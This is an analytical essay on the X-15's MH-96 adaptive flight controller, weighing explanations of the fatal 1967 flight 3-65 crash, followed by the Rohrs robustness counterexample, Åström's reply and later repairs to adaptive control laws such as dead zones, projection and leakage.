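That verdict covers several features together. For flight outside the atmosphere, the pilot cited the autopilot's ability to hold an attitude, the stick's command of rate, and the well-designed right-hand controller. None of these requires adaptation. For re-entry, he cited the shared stick, the blending of thrusters with the tail, and high-gain damping. The damping depended most on the gain changer, and the blending used the gain changer's output as a switch. Barshi, Statler and Orr note in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that the third X-15 also had a cockpit display that differed in important ways from those of the other two.

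The adaptive and fixed-gain flights were not matched. *Summary of High-Altitude and Entry Flight Control Experience with the X-15 Airplane* (Holleman, 1966) states that most of the high-altitude flights used the adaptive aircraft because of its performance and reliability. Planners had therefore sent it on the missions it suited best, which left fewer fixed-gain flights in the one region where the ratings differed. In one example, a pilot making his first flight at very low dynamic pressure took a fixed-gain aircraft to 217,000 feet. He operated the thrusters directly, overshot one requested angle and missed another. A different pilot, using the MH-96's rate command, reached 223,700 feet, set up and held the requested re-entry angle, and used much less thruster fuel. Both called their tasks generally satisfactory. On a third flight, the most experienced of the three pilots used direct thruster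 control with simple damping added. He kept within the requested limits and judged the system excellent for the job. Pilot experience could account for much of the difference between these flights.

Holleman concludes that pilots performed about equally well with all the thruster control systems. This is compatible with the later NASA report's enthusiastic assessment of the adaptive system, because a pilot can reach the same accuracy by working harder. According to that report, the adaptive aircraft mainly reduced the pilot's workload. He had time to check instruments and even to go "sightseeing", while re-entry in a fixed-gain aircraft took all his attention.

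The evidence that the MH-96 could cope with an altered aircraft is also limited. In the simulator, engineers changed the X-15's stability in pitch and its tendency to roll when sliding sideways. The adaptive system kept handling acceptable even at values that made the aircraft impossible to fly without a damping system. But this does not show how a fixed-gain system would have fared, and the result applies to operation near the critical gain. In flight, a half-inch coating of heat-shield material on one side of the tail had no effect on handling. Yet before NASA removed the lower rudder in 1962, it deleted two of the MH-96's control loops, because simulations suggested that they would destabilize the aircraft without the rudder. NASA took this as evidence that the system was sensitive to changes in the aircraft. After reinstalling one of the loops, the staff found that it made no measurable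 difference in flight, and they counted that in the system's favour.

The flight records do not establish that the adaptive system was more reliable. It had only two persistent failures in 65 flights, while Tremant found malfunctions on 25 per cent of the first 45 X-15 flights, all flown with the earlier system. But those were the first years of a new aircraft, human error caused 70 per cent of the malfunctions, and Tremant counted brief faults as well as persistent ones. NASA estimated 200 hours between failures for the MH-96 and 100 for the fixed-gain system. The 65 flights, at 12 minutes each, total 13 hours of free flight, far too little to tell those two figures apart. The MH-96 also had duplicate channels, a form of redundancy that does not depend on adaptation, although the gain changer helped by raising the gain of the surviving channel when the other failed.

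The fixed-gain record supports a firmer conclusion. Tremant reports that a single setting of the pilot's gain switches would have served for missions beyond the speeds and altitudes North American designed the aircraft for, which nobody had expected during its development. Thompson and Welsh conclude that fixed gains gave satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6, and that adaptive systems did not substantially improve handling even on the X-15. This is hard to dispute for most of the flight, and the engineers who expected a constant-gain autopilot to fail over such a range were wrong about this aircraft.

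The X-15 flights don't show whether the adaptive MH-96 would have handled re-entry better than a more capable fixed-gain system, because the fixed-gain aircraft had only simple dampers. Thompson and Welsh suggest that a designer could give a fixed-gain system rate command and hold modes, and switch between several preset gains where one was not enough. That might have closed most of the gap, but it would have needed a reliable measure of flight conditions at heights where X-15 pilots no longer used their conventional airspeed and altitude readings. The MH-96 needed no such measurement.

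## The 1967 X-15 crash and its competing explanations

On 15 November 1967 the third X-15 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force. It was the 65th flight of the MH-96, the aircraft's adaptive controller. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The NASA staff who ran the flights published an explanation soon afterwards. Control theorists at MIT and Boeing published another in 2008, and a NASA review team re-examined the accident in 2014. The three groups used different methods and disagreed about how much adaptation was to blame.

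### From launch to break-up

The flight plan called for a climb to about 250,000 feet and a full schedule of experiments. One experiment used a motor-driven probe in a pod on the right wingtip. The *X-15 Operations Flight Report* (Capasso, 1967) lists the probe among the equipment that the crew had newly made operational. The probe had never run on a high-altitude flight. Barshi and colleagues, members of the 2014 review team, found that managers had not required tests of such equipment under the conditions it would meet in flight, because they did not consider it critical to the flight.

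In their reconstruction, the B-52 released the X-15 at 10:30:07, and Adams lit the rocket and climbed steeply. At 10:31:07, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor began to arc. Sparks jump more easily in thin air, so a motor that runs without arcing on the ground can arc at altitude. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for two minutes and 46 seconds, and noise appeared in every channel of the telemetry, the measurements the aircraft radioed to the ground.

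At 10:31:28 Adams reported warning lights for the inertial system, which calculated the aircraft's speed, height and attitude from motion sensors. Six seconds later he put his main attitude display into precision mode and switched several other readings to the inertial system, although its warning lights were still on. Between 10:31:40 and 10:32:00 he rocked the wings as planned but banked further than specified, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that the pitch and roll dampers had switched off. Capasso records that they were soon working again.

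The aircraft reached its peak altitude at about 10:32:51. At 10:33:05 Adams switched from the MH-96's combined stick to the left-hand stick, which fired the thrusters directly. At 10:33:39 he said that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 he said that he was in a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5.

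At 10:34:30, after three turns of the spin, the X-15 came out into an upside-down dive at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, driving the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54, less than five minutes after launch.

### What Adams and the controllers could see

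The drift did no harm at the top of the climb, where there was almost no air and the aircraft could coast sideways along the same path. A pilot feels nothing in such thin air, so Adams had to learn from his instruments that the nose was pointing the wrong way. The drift becomes dangerous on the way down, when the thickening air pushes on the side of the fuselage.

The main instrument was an attitude indicator with two crossed bars. According to a 1971 NASA description, the bars normally showed errors in angle of attack and sideslip, and at high altitude pilots usually switched the sideslip bar to show heading error. The indicator in the third X-15 also had a precision mode, which pilots used only occasionally. Barshi and colleagues found evidence that Adams, once he had taken the left-hand stick, reacted to the precision mode as though the indicator were in its normal mode. A pilot who makes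 that mistake tries to correct an error that the instrument is not showing. Adams did not correct the heading error. He also had no reliable second source of information at that height if the inertial computer failed.

The accident board in 1968 also suspected vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board recommended medically screening future X-15 pilots for it. Barshi and colleagues call the vertigo explanation speculation, and found no sign that disorientation affected Adams during the boost or the experiments. They attribute more to his workload, because he was managing several malfunctions while trying to fly precise manoeuvres with thrusters that worked only intermittently.

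The controllers on the ground had several signs of trouble. All their data had become erratic a minute after launch. One controller noticed that the telemetered height and speed disagreed with the radar. Another saw the servos moving much more than usual while Adams rocked the wings, and told the flight controller, who was talking to Adams by radio, that the pilot had a control problem. The flight controller also acknowledged the reports about the warning lights and the dampers.

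None of this changed what he told Adams. Fifteen seconds after the damper report he said "You are looking real good, right on the heading, Mike." At 10:33:25, with the nose far out of line, he said that Adams was a little high but in "real good shape". Two seconds after Adams reported the spin, the controller asked him to bring in his experiment and turn on a camera. The radar may partly explain this, because it tracks an aircraft's path but cannot show where its nose is pointing. According to Popular Science, the board recommended a heading indicator for the control room. Barshi and colleagues judge that the aircraft could very likely have been recovered if the controllers had called off the mission when they had clear evidence of malfunctions.

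### Noise first, then saturation

By 1970, Thompson and Welsh had published some of the NASA engineers' recordings from the flight. The adaptive system worked normally for about 60 seconds. The electrical noise then reached the gain changer, even though the designers had supposedly isolated the system from such disturbances. The noise repeatedly drove the gain below the critical value and slowed its return.

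In near-vacuum, a low gain could also disarm the thrusters and leave the pilot with no effective control. This fits Barshi and colleagues' finding that Adams had no reliable control while the disturbance lasted. The 1971 NASA report includes a recording from an X-15 flight on which electrical noise degraded the adaptive system so badly that the pilot gave up its blended controls and operated the thrusters by hand, as Adams did.

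After the spin, the problem was the opposite. NASA's 1971 explanation is *saturation*, meaning that the pitch loop was already moving the tail as fast as it could go, which left no speed for roll. NASA wrote that the aircraft lost its damping and effective control, and that the swinging left over from the spin continued until the forces exceeded the structure's strength.

The X-15's airframe also readily transferred motion from one axis to another. In *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*, Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025) calculate a ratio that depends on an aircraft's mass distribution and governs how readily the aircraft, when rotating, exchanges energy between its pitching and its rolling and yawing motions. The X-15's ratio is about 0.93, which they regard as making it highly prone to such exchange.

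The 1971 account has the advantage of coming from people who had watched the same failure on two earlier flights, and it rests on the aircraft's own record. However, it covers only the last half-minute. NASA offered saturation as the reason the X-15 broke up after the spin, but the report does not explain how the aircraft came to be flying sideways or include a test of whether a lower gain would have saved it.

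### A simulated failure of one control surface

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), tried to reproduce the crash in a computer simulation. Their model of the X-15 could move and rotate in every direction and used aerodynamic data from flights, wind tunnels and theory. They connected it to a reconstruction of the MH-96 and replaced the pilot with an outer control loop that kept the simulated aircraft close to a planned height and speed.

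To represent the electrical disturbance, Dydek and colleagues assumed that 80 seconds into the flight the right half of the horizontal tail permanently lost 80 per cent of its effect. The simulated heading drifted to about 15 degrees and stayed near there as the aircraft approached its peak altitude. The aircraft then departed sharply from its planned path and entered a spinning dive, and an oscillation appeared in the adaptive gain system. Unlike in the real flight, the planned wing-rocking did not become excessive and the aircraft never recovered from its spin. The researchers attribute the second difference to Adams's spin-recovery techniques, which their controller did not include.

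This shows that a large, lasting, one-sided failure would have been enough to cause something like the crash, but it is weak evidence that such a failure occurred. Many faults could push an aircraft's nose to one side and eventually make it spin, and the paper gives no independent evidence that the right tail surface lost most of its effect. The simulated loss was permanent, while the arcing stopped at 10:33:53, before the spin and well before the limit cycle. Thompson and Welsh describe the arcing as affecting the gains.

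Dydek and colleagues write that flight data from the crash were not available, and they took the sequence of events mostly from the radio transcript in a NASA history. But Thompson and Welsh had printed a recording of the flight in 1970. It included height, attitude, pitch gain and the position of the servo on the right half of the tail, the surface whose failure the simulation assumed.

The model's actuators differed even more from the real ones. They could move up to 30 degrees in either direction, but the paper states no limit on their speed. With the stated natural frequency of 90 cycles per second, a simulated tail surface first reaches a 10-degree command in about six thousandths of a second, while the X-15's tail needed nearly four tenths of a second. The simulation therefore cannot have reproduced the oscillation NASA described, in which the tail moved at its maximum speed and still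 fell behind its commands.

The simulated oscillation also came late. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007), the master's thesis behind the paper, shows it between 250 and 275 seconds, when it prevented the gain changer from setting the gain correctly. In the 2008 paper, Dydek and his co-authors concede that the model probably stops being accurate soon after the dive starts, which they place between 250 and 300 seconds. They therefore had the least confidence in the part of the simulation that bears most directly on adaptation.

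### The redesigned controller

In the same simulation, Dydek and colleagues replaced the MH-96 with a controller they call provably correct. Most of it is a gain schedule. They computed fixed gains at ten points along the planned trajectory and included terms that accumulate roll and yaw errors, so that a steady drift produces a growing correction. An adaptive part adds another correction, which it adjusts to make the damaged aircraft respond like the undamaged one.

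The adaptive part avoids one of the MH-96's flaws. Let e be the gap between the aircraft's motion and that of the reference model. Part of this gap arises only because a control surface has reached the end of its travel, and changing the parameters cannot remove that part. The limits of travel are known, so the controller can calculate that part, eΔ, and adapt only to the remainder, e − eΔ. Without this subtraction, the parameters would keep changing in response to an error they could not reduce. The designers also capped the size of the parameters.

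With the damaged tail, the MH-96 lost control, while the new controller completed the flight almost as accurately as in the undamaged case. Its controls were at or near their limits for long periods because the damaged surface had an effective range of only 6 degrees in either direction.

The simulations by Dydek and colleagues fall far short of supporting their conclusion that with such a design, all 200 flights "without a single exception, would have been performed safely". They chose the ten points along one planned trajectory and did not try to cover the whole range of flight, and only 65 of the 199 X-15 flights used the adaptive controller. The stability proof also relies on equations linearized around the planned path, and an aircraft in a spin is far from that path.

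The more important gap for the dispute between fixed and adaptive control is that Dydek and colleagues do not report how the gain schedule would have handled the damaged tail without the adaptive part. They credit their success partly to the well-designed gain schedule and to measuring more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96 did, neither of which requires adaptation.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later presented the analysis to a wider engineering audience in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). There they described it more cautiously, as a study of how the events "might have led" to the crash.

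### The 2014 review

NASA's review team looked at the whole flight, including the people involved. *NASA's First Hypersonic Research Aircraft* is Orr's outline of a lecture on the accident. Orr says he was the team's technical lead, and the lecture pays special attention to how the control systems, the pilot and the ground crew affected one another.

Barshi and colleagues identify management's failure to require testing of the experimental equipment as the underlying cause of the accident. The more immediate cause, in their account, was that neither the aircraft's design nor the ground controllers warned Adams that he might have control problems and false readings. Their eight contributing factors include the MH-96's tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain and a design that let the MH-96's faults interfere with the pilot's control. Five of the other six concern the display, the missing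 backup instruments and Adams's actions.

Yet their last conclusion is that control-surface oscillations induced by the MH-96 destroyed the aircraft. The two findings are compatible because the adaptive system was one of several factors in the loss of control, and it then broke up the aircraft after Adams had recovered from the spin.

They add that Adams should have disengaged the MH-96 when he took the left-hand stick, and that doing so would probably have prevented the limit cycle that broke up the aircraft. Their evidence suggests that he forgot. But disengaging it would also have removed the damping it provided, and NASA wrote in 1971 that an X-15 had a low probability of returning safely from high altitude without artificial damping. Lorenzo and colleagues explain that, at the same dynamic pressure, the air's damping of an aircraft weakens as speed rises, falling by a factor of about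 twenty between 200 and 4,000 knots. It is therefore much less certain that disengaging the MH-96 would have saved Adams.

The review's larger judgments are also counterfactual. Orr and colleagues analyzed reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the control system, and concluded that the failures of power, instruments and controls substantially affected the decisions that led to an "inevitable loss of control". Barshi and colleagues think the flight was probably recoverable until the controllers let it continue. Both can be right if the loss became inevitable only after those decisions. Adams's belief about his display is still an inference from his control movements.

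### An unstable law, a high gain or slow actuators

Short accounts tend to give the adaptive system a simpler role. The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017) says that Honeywell's system "caused the vehicle to begin oscillating". That could mean three things, each of which suggests a different repair. The adaptation law itself may have been unstable, as the MIT rule is under a large command. The law may have left the gain too high for the conditions. Or the fixed parts of the loop, such as the actuators and filters, may have turned that gain into a violent oscillation.

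There is little evidence that the adaptation law was unstable. The MIT rule diverges because θ keeps changing, whereas the MH-96's gain could move only between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. The gain changer did fail to detect an oscillation once the electronics had saturated, which was a fault in the adaptation. But a gain stuck at its maximum is constant, and a loop whose constant gain is too high will oscillate even without an adaptation law.

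The explanation that the gain was too high has much better support. Slack in the linkages had regularly kept the gain near its maximum during re-entry, and NASA blamed excessive gain for the earlier losses of roll control. On the last flight the gain also had to fall very quickly. Dydek and colleagues put the recovery from the spin at 118,000 feet and the break-up at about 65,000 feet, where the air is roughly twelve times as dense. The X-15 descended between those altitudes in 24 seconds. Even allowing for the speed it lost on the way, the highest gain at which the loop was stable must have dropped several-fold.

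The actuators' limited speed explains how high gain led to a limit cycle at full travel. Suppose that the aircraft swings once a second, rotating at up to 20 degrees per second each way, and that the controller commands half a degree of tail movement for every degree per second. The tail would then have to move 10 degrees each way, which requires a peak speed of 63 degrees per second. It can move at only 26, so it zigzags between plus and minus 6.5 degrees and lags the command by about 50° of phase. If the swing doubles in size, the tail still moves only 6.5 degrees each way, and the lag grows to about 71°. The tail's response therefore becomes later, and weaker relative to the swing, when the aircraft needs more damping.

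With a gain of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the original swing requires only 2 degrees of tail deflection and a peak speed of about 13 degrees per second. The tail can move that fast, so the actuator's speed limit adds no lag. The notch filter also adds phase lag, which had already caused limit cycles during development. When a filter uses up much of the loop's phase margin, little remains to absorb the lag of an actuator that falls behind by 50° or more. This calculation applies to both fixed and adaptive gains, and rate limiting has also contributed to crashes of aircraft with fixed control laws.

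The most plausible account of the last 17 seconds is therefore that the gain was too high for the loop's slow actuators. The gain changer set the gain, and the fixed parts of the system determined what happened at that gain. Thompson and Welsh came close to this explanation in 1970, when they wrote that the problems of saturation and shared control surfaces were not unique to adaptive systems, but that high-gain adaptive designs magnified them.

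Earlier in the flight, the noise drove the gain too low. This could not have happened in a fixed-gain X-15, so Adams might have kept better control. But the inertial system, the display and the controllers' silence about the malfunctions would have been the same with any damping system, and he might still have drifted sideways.

### How adaptive control remembers the crash

Despite this, the crash became the field's usual warning about adaptation without a proof of stability. Dydek's thesis opens with it as an example of the "disastrous consequences" of early adaptive controllers with unproven stability. The 2008 paper concludes that the crash highlighted the MH-96's lack of such a proof and that four decades of theory had fixed this. The 2010 version of the analysis won an Outstanding Paper Award from the IEEE Control Systems Society in 2011.

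The crash is easy to remember this way partly because there was no second fatal accident to compare it with, so engineers cannot separate what was peculiar to the MH-96 from what was true of adaptive controllers in general. The adaptive system was also visibly shaking the aircraft when it broke up, which is more striking than an arcing motor or a misread display. Finally, the story suited a field whose main achievement since the 1970s has been proving that its controllers are stable, because a crash attributed to the lack of a proof gives those proofs an obvious purpose.

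The accident record provides little evidence about whether adaptive control was more dangerous. The third X-15 made 65 of the program's 199 flights. If every flight had carried the same risk, there would have been about a one in three chance that a single fatal crash involved that aircraft. It also flew most of the high-altitude missions, which were riskier than average.

A proof would have prevented this crash only if it had covered what went wrong. The stability proofs of the 1970s and 1980s treated the parameters in the plant's equations as unknown and assumed that the controller's commands reached the plant in full. They did not cover noise that resembles an oscillation, or a tail that cannot move faster than 26 degrees per second. In their 2010 paper, Dydek and colleagues extended their proof to actuators that saturate in position, but the X-15's actuators had saturated in speed.

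## The Rohrs counterexample and the repairs it prompted

By 1980 several groups had proved that their adaptive controllers were stable, and Charles Rohrs, a doctoral student at MIT, checked what happened when the conditions of the proofs failed slightly. In his thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs (1982) covered nearly every type of adaptive controller then in the literature and concluded that engineers could not rely on any of them in a practical design. He published the result with his supervisors, Michael Athans and Lena Valavani, and with Gunter Stein, one of the thesis's readers. Valavani had helped develop one of the algorithms he criticized.

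### What the proofs assumed

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, point out that all the proofs assume the designer knows the plant's *relative degree*, which is its number of poles minus its number of zeros, and an upper limit on its number of poles. A pole is a lag in the plant's equations, and a zero is a term that offsets the lag of one pole at high frequencies. For a digital controller, the equivalent assumption is that the plant's delay lasts a known, whole number of sampling periods. The proofs also leave out disturbances.

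The relative degree matters because each surplus pole delays a signal by 90° at high frequencies. A designer who knows the relative degree can arrange the equations so that the error passes through a block that never delays a signal by more than 90°. Parks's redesign of the MIT rule needed this property, called *strictly positive real*. The proofs connect this block in a loop with the adaptation, which is *passive*, meaning it never gives out more energy than it has taken in. Such a loop is stable no matter how strongly the adaptation reacts.

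The stability proofs for adaptive controllers assumed an upper limit on the number of poles in the plant, and real plants violate that assumption. Sensors, actuators and vibrations all add poles, and with even a small pure delay their number has no upper limit. Designers usually know a bound on how strongly a plant responds at high frequencies, but they rarely know its phase there, and the proofs depended on the phase.

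### Six simulations

The example that became famous has a plant that the designer believes to be 2/(s + 1), a single lag of one second. The real plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The second factor consists of two lags of about a fifteenth of a second each. At one radian per second it adds about 7° of phase lag, so slow tests would hardly reveal it. The controller is u = kᵣr + k_y·y, where r is the command and y the measured output, and the reference model is 3/(s + 3). Without the hidden factor, the ideal gains would be kᵣ = 1.5 and k_y = −1. The simulations start at 1.14 and −0.65, and the controller changes each gain at the rate k' = −(error) × (the signal that the gain multiplies), a law derived from stability theory.

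A fixed controller with the starting gains would be far from instability, because even with the hidden factor included, the loop stays stable until k_y falls to about −17, which is 26 times its starting value. No command or disturbance can destabilise a fixed linear loop, so the adaptation causes the adaptive version's failures.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, report these runs:

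| Command | Disturbance at the output | Result | Length of the published plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable | 20 s |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability | 20 s |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable | 72 s |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | unstable | 560 s |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | unstable | 1,120 s |
| 2.0, with a less damped hidden factor | 0.1 sin 8t | unstable | 560 s |

Rohrs and his colleagues chose the large amplitude of 1.85 so that the first run would fail within a reasonable simulation time. In the last run, the hidden factor oscillated more easily and at a lower frequency, so a disturbance one fifth as large made the system fail in about the same time.

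### Phase reversal

The runs at 16.1 radians per second fail because of the phase. Suppose one gain multiplies a signal containing c·sin ωt, and the error is a·sin(ωt + φ). The adaptation law multiplies the signal by the error, and the product of the two sine waves has a constant part, ½ac·cos φ, and a part that oscillates at twice the frequency. The oscillating part averages out, but the constant part accumulates, so the gain moves by about ½ac·cos φ every second.

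The controller then multiplies this moving gain by the same signal again, so the plant receives a sine wave of frequency ω whose amplitude, ½ac²t·cos φ, grows steadily with time. In effect, the adaptation amplifies that one frequency without limit. The paper proves this by showing that the ratio of the size of the adaptation's output to the size of the error going in grows in proportion to time.

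The amplifier's growing gain need not cause harm as long as the rest of the loop delays the sine wave by less than 180°. At 16.1 radians per second the delay is exactly 180°, so the correction adds to the error. The output at first grew in proportion to time. Once the total gain around the loop passed one, all the signals grew explosively. Both controller gains were still well within the range where a fixed controller would have been stable, so an engineer checking their current values would have found nothing wrong.

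*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983), an earlier version of the journal paper, gives the phase lag at 8 radians per second as 133°. The stability proofs allow at most 90°, yet the run with a command at that frequency did not go unstable. The proofs' condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for stability, and a controller that violates it may still work for some commands.

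### Parameter drift

The fourth and fifth runs instead fail through *parameter drift*, a slow, unbounded movement of the parameters caused by an error that adaptation cannot remove. A disturbance at the output enters both the measured output and the error, and the adaptation law for k_y multiplies the two. The product contains the square of the disturbance remaining in the loop. This square is positive on average at any frequency, so k_y keeps moving in one direction.

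The scalar example from the start of this subject shows how long drift takes. Let a = 1 and γ = 1, and add a constant disturbance d, so that

x' = x + u + d, u = −Kx, K' = x²

Once K is above 1, x settles where the terms on the right cancel, at x = d/(K − 1). The law for K becomes

K' = d²/(K − 1)²

This is never zero, so K never stops rising. If K starts near 1, integration gives (K − 1)³ = 3d²t.

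Now put two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds each between the controller and the plant. The characteristic equation is (s − 1)(0.1s + 1)² + K = 0, which multiplies out to

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (K − 1) = 0

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, the loop is stable only if 0.19 × 0.8 exceeds 0.01(K − 1), so it becomes unstable when K reaches 16.2. With d = 1, K gets there in 15.2³/3 ≈ 1,170 seconds, or about 19.5 minutes. Halving d makes K rise a quarter as fast, so instability takes four times as long, about 78 minutes.

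Until then the controller seems to be improving, and its error is smallest just before it becomes unstable. After 100 seconds K is 7.7 and x has fallen to 0.15. After ten minutes K is 13.2 and x is 0.08, and just before the limit x is 0.066.

The fifth run is almost the same problem. With a command of zero, only k_y changes and the measured output is the error, so K = −k_y again rises at a rate equal to the squared output. The steady output is 3/(1 + 2K), and K reaches the limit of 17 after about 800 seconds. This agrees with the published plot, where the output stays steady for a long time and the instability appears before 1,120 seconds.

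### How small a disturbance, and how strong a verdict

Rohrs and colleagues state that drift destabilises the system however small the disturbance is, and that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance. The first claim is true of the equations, but the second makes it much less alarming. In his thesis, Rohrs had simulated disturbances of a few millionths, including a constant one of 0.000003 with a command of zero. In the 1983 version, Rohrs and colleagues thank Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic for pointing out errors in the earlier simulations. The corrected run with a command of zero uses a disturbance a million times larger. By the inverse-square rule, the original disturbance would take about 25 million years to cause a failure.

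The algorithms are still unreliable in practice, because moderate disturbances are common and aircraft and factories run for far longer than 1,170 seconds. The runs at 16.1 radians per second also fail without a period of slow drift first.

In 1983 Rohrs and three colleagues wrote that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods, and claimed that any command leaving a lasting error would also cause instability. The 1985 version drops the claim about instability and limits the criticism to the algorithms as published. It also reports that low-pass filters, which others had suggested as a remedy, do not help. Filtering the plant's output leaves the basic problem unchanged, and filtering the error only lowers the frequency that destabilises the loop.

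Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005) describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and argues that people will trust the technology only if researchers can explain such failures. Engineers later based flight tests on the counterexample, and Altın and Barton used it to show the same lack of robustness in adaptive iterative learning control, where a machine repeats a task and corrects itself between attempts.

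### Åström's reply

The journal printed a commentary by Åström directly after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues. One of the algorithms they criticised was the self-tuning regulator he had developed with Björn Wittenmark. He accepted the simulations and thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment", but thought infinite gain did not fully explain the problem. In his view, the controller was estimating two numbers from data that could determine only one.

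The example bears him out when the command is constant. In the steady state the plant's output is 2kᵣr/(1 − 2k_y), and the model's output is r. They are equal whenever

kᵣ + k_y = 0.5

Every pair of gains on this line gives zero error, including the ideal pair (1.5, −1) and the unstable pair (18.5, −18). Nothing in the data holds the gains at one point, so a disturbance can push them along the line until they reach the unstable part.

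Åström calls the missing condition *persistent excitation*, meaning an input varied enough to identify the unknown parameters. A constant command is exciting of order one and determines one parameter. A sine wave determines two, because the plant's response has both a size and a delay. But the sine wave must be slow enough for the designer's model to be accurate, and large enough to outweigh noise and high-frequency commands.

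Both sides agreed on why the command at 16.1 radians per second destabilised the loop. The command was varied enough by the usual measure, but it excited the plant at a frequency where the model was wrong. Rohrs and colleagues also acknowledged that enough excitation lets an adaptive system tolerate some modelling error and some disturbance, but they warned that the tolerable amounts may be extremely small.

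Åström also raised the main practical objection to his own remedy, that a designer often cannot choose the command. A pilot flying straight and level, for example, gives a constant one. Åström suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is too low, either adding small test movements or switching the adaptation off. He summed this up as the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Several practical adaptive systems already did something similar, which may partly explain why they had worked better than the theory suggested.

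### Repairing the adaptation law

Researchers were already looking for repairs before 1982. The list in Annaswamy and Fradkov's survey begins with Egardt in 1979, and Rohrs examined Egardt's modifications in his thesis. The survey divides the repairs into those that keep the adaptive law and rely on persistent excitation, and those that change the law. The two kinds can be compared on the scalar example with d = 1 and the two actuator lags, where the unrepaired law fails after 1,170 seconds.

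A **dead zone** switches adaptation off when the error is small:

K' = γx² if |x| > Δ, and K' = 0 otherwise

With Δ = 0.1, K stops at 11 after about 330 seconds, when x has fallen to 0.1. K is then below the loop's limit of 16.2, but x stays at 0.1 for as long as the disturbance lasts. The designer has to know how large the disturbance can be, because if it exceeds about 1.5, the error remains outside the dead zone until K has passed the limit. Widening the zone protects against larger disturbances but leaves a larger error uncorrected.

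**Projection** keeps the parameters inside a region that the designer has chosen in advance. For a single gain this is a cap:

K' = γx² if K < K_max, and K' = 0 otherwise

With several parameters, the law runs normally inside the region, and at the boundary it removes any outward component of the update. With K_max = 6, the scalar loop stays stable and x settles at 0.2.

Projection requires the designer to know where the safe region lies. In the scalar example, K ends up at 6 under a lasting disturbance, so a fixed gain of 6 would stabilise the same plants without adaptation. This argument for a fixed gain is weaker when there are several parameters, because the region may contain a good controller for each plant but no single controller that suits them all.

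**Leakage**, or the *σ-modification* of Ioannou and Kokotovic, pulls the parameter back towards zero all the time:

K' = γx² − σK

With σ = 0.01, the upward push and the leak balance at K = 5.3, where x is 0.23. With σ = 0.001, they balance at K = 10.7, where x is 0.10. Here the designer needs no bound on the disturbance or the parameters to prove that all signals stay bounded, at least without the lags. With the lags, σ has to exceed about 0.0003 to keep K below 16.2, so the designer still has to know something about the lags.

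Leakage does its damage when nothing is wrong. If there is no disturbance and x is close to zero, K leaks away until it no longer stabilises the plant. One can make it leak towards a preferred value instead of zero, but this helps only if the preferred value is a good one. A variant, the *e-modification*, multiplies the leak by the size of the error:

K' = γx² − ν|x|K

The gain then stops leaking when the error vanishes.

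**Normalisation**, the division by signal size that freed the MIT rule from its limit on commands, gives this law:

K' = γx²/(1 + x²)

Normalisation is meant to deal with unmodelled dynamics. The error caused by a hidden lag grows with the signals passing through the plant, so no fixed dead zone can be wide enough for it. If the adaptive law divides by a running measure of the recent size of those signals, the error becomes a bounded disturbance, which a dead zone, projection or leakage can then handle. Normalisation does almost nothing against drift, because the signals are small while the parameter drifts. In the example it postpones the failure from 1,171 seconds to 1,186. Designers therefore usually combine it with one of the other repairs. Its drawback is that it slows adaptation during upsets, when the signals are large.

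**Persistent excitation** leaves the law as it was and makes a demand on the signals. Let φ be the list of signals that the adapted gains multiply. The condition is that there are a time T and a positive number α such that, for every starting time t,

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrated from t to t + T

The condition requires φ to vary in all directions by at least a minimum amount over every stretch of length T. Under a constant command, the signals r and y in the Rohrs example are both constant, so φ always points in the same direction and the condition fails. If it holds, the parameters converge to their correct values when the model is exact, and a disturbance shifts them by a limited amount. However, the plant must keep moving to meet the condition. Passengers would object to an airliner that rocked its wings throughout the flight so that its autopilot could learn, and in a chemical plant the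 test movements spoil some of the product.

### Bursting

The repairs that change the adaptation law keep the parameters bounded but still let them drift within those bounds. Errors then stay small for a long time, suddenly become large, and shrink again as the controller relearns. Control engineers call this *bursting*. Åström's outline in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* separates deterministic mechanisms from stochastic ones, so random noise is not the only cause.

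Leakage produces a burst in the scalar example even without a disturbance. Take a = 1, γ = 1 and σ = 0.01, with K starting at 2 and x at 0.1. At first x decays rapidly while K slowly leaks away. After about 70 seconds K falls below 1 and the plant becomes unstable, but x is still too close to zero for the instability to show. After about 160 seconds x surges to 0.6, which drives K back above 1, and the cycle begins again. The surges get smaller until x settles at 0.1 and K at 1, on the edge of instability. The unrepaired law would have brought x to zero and left K at about 2.

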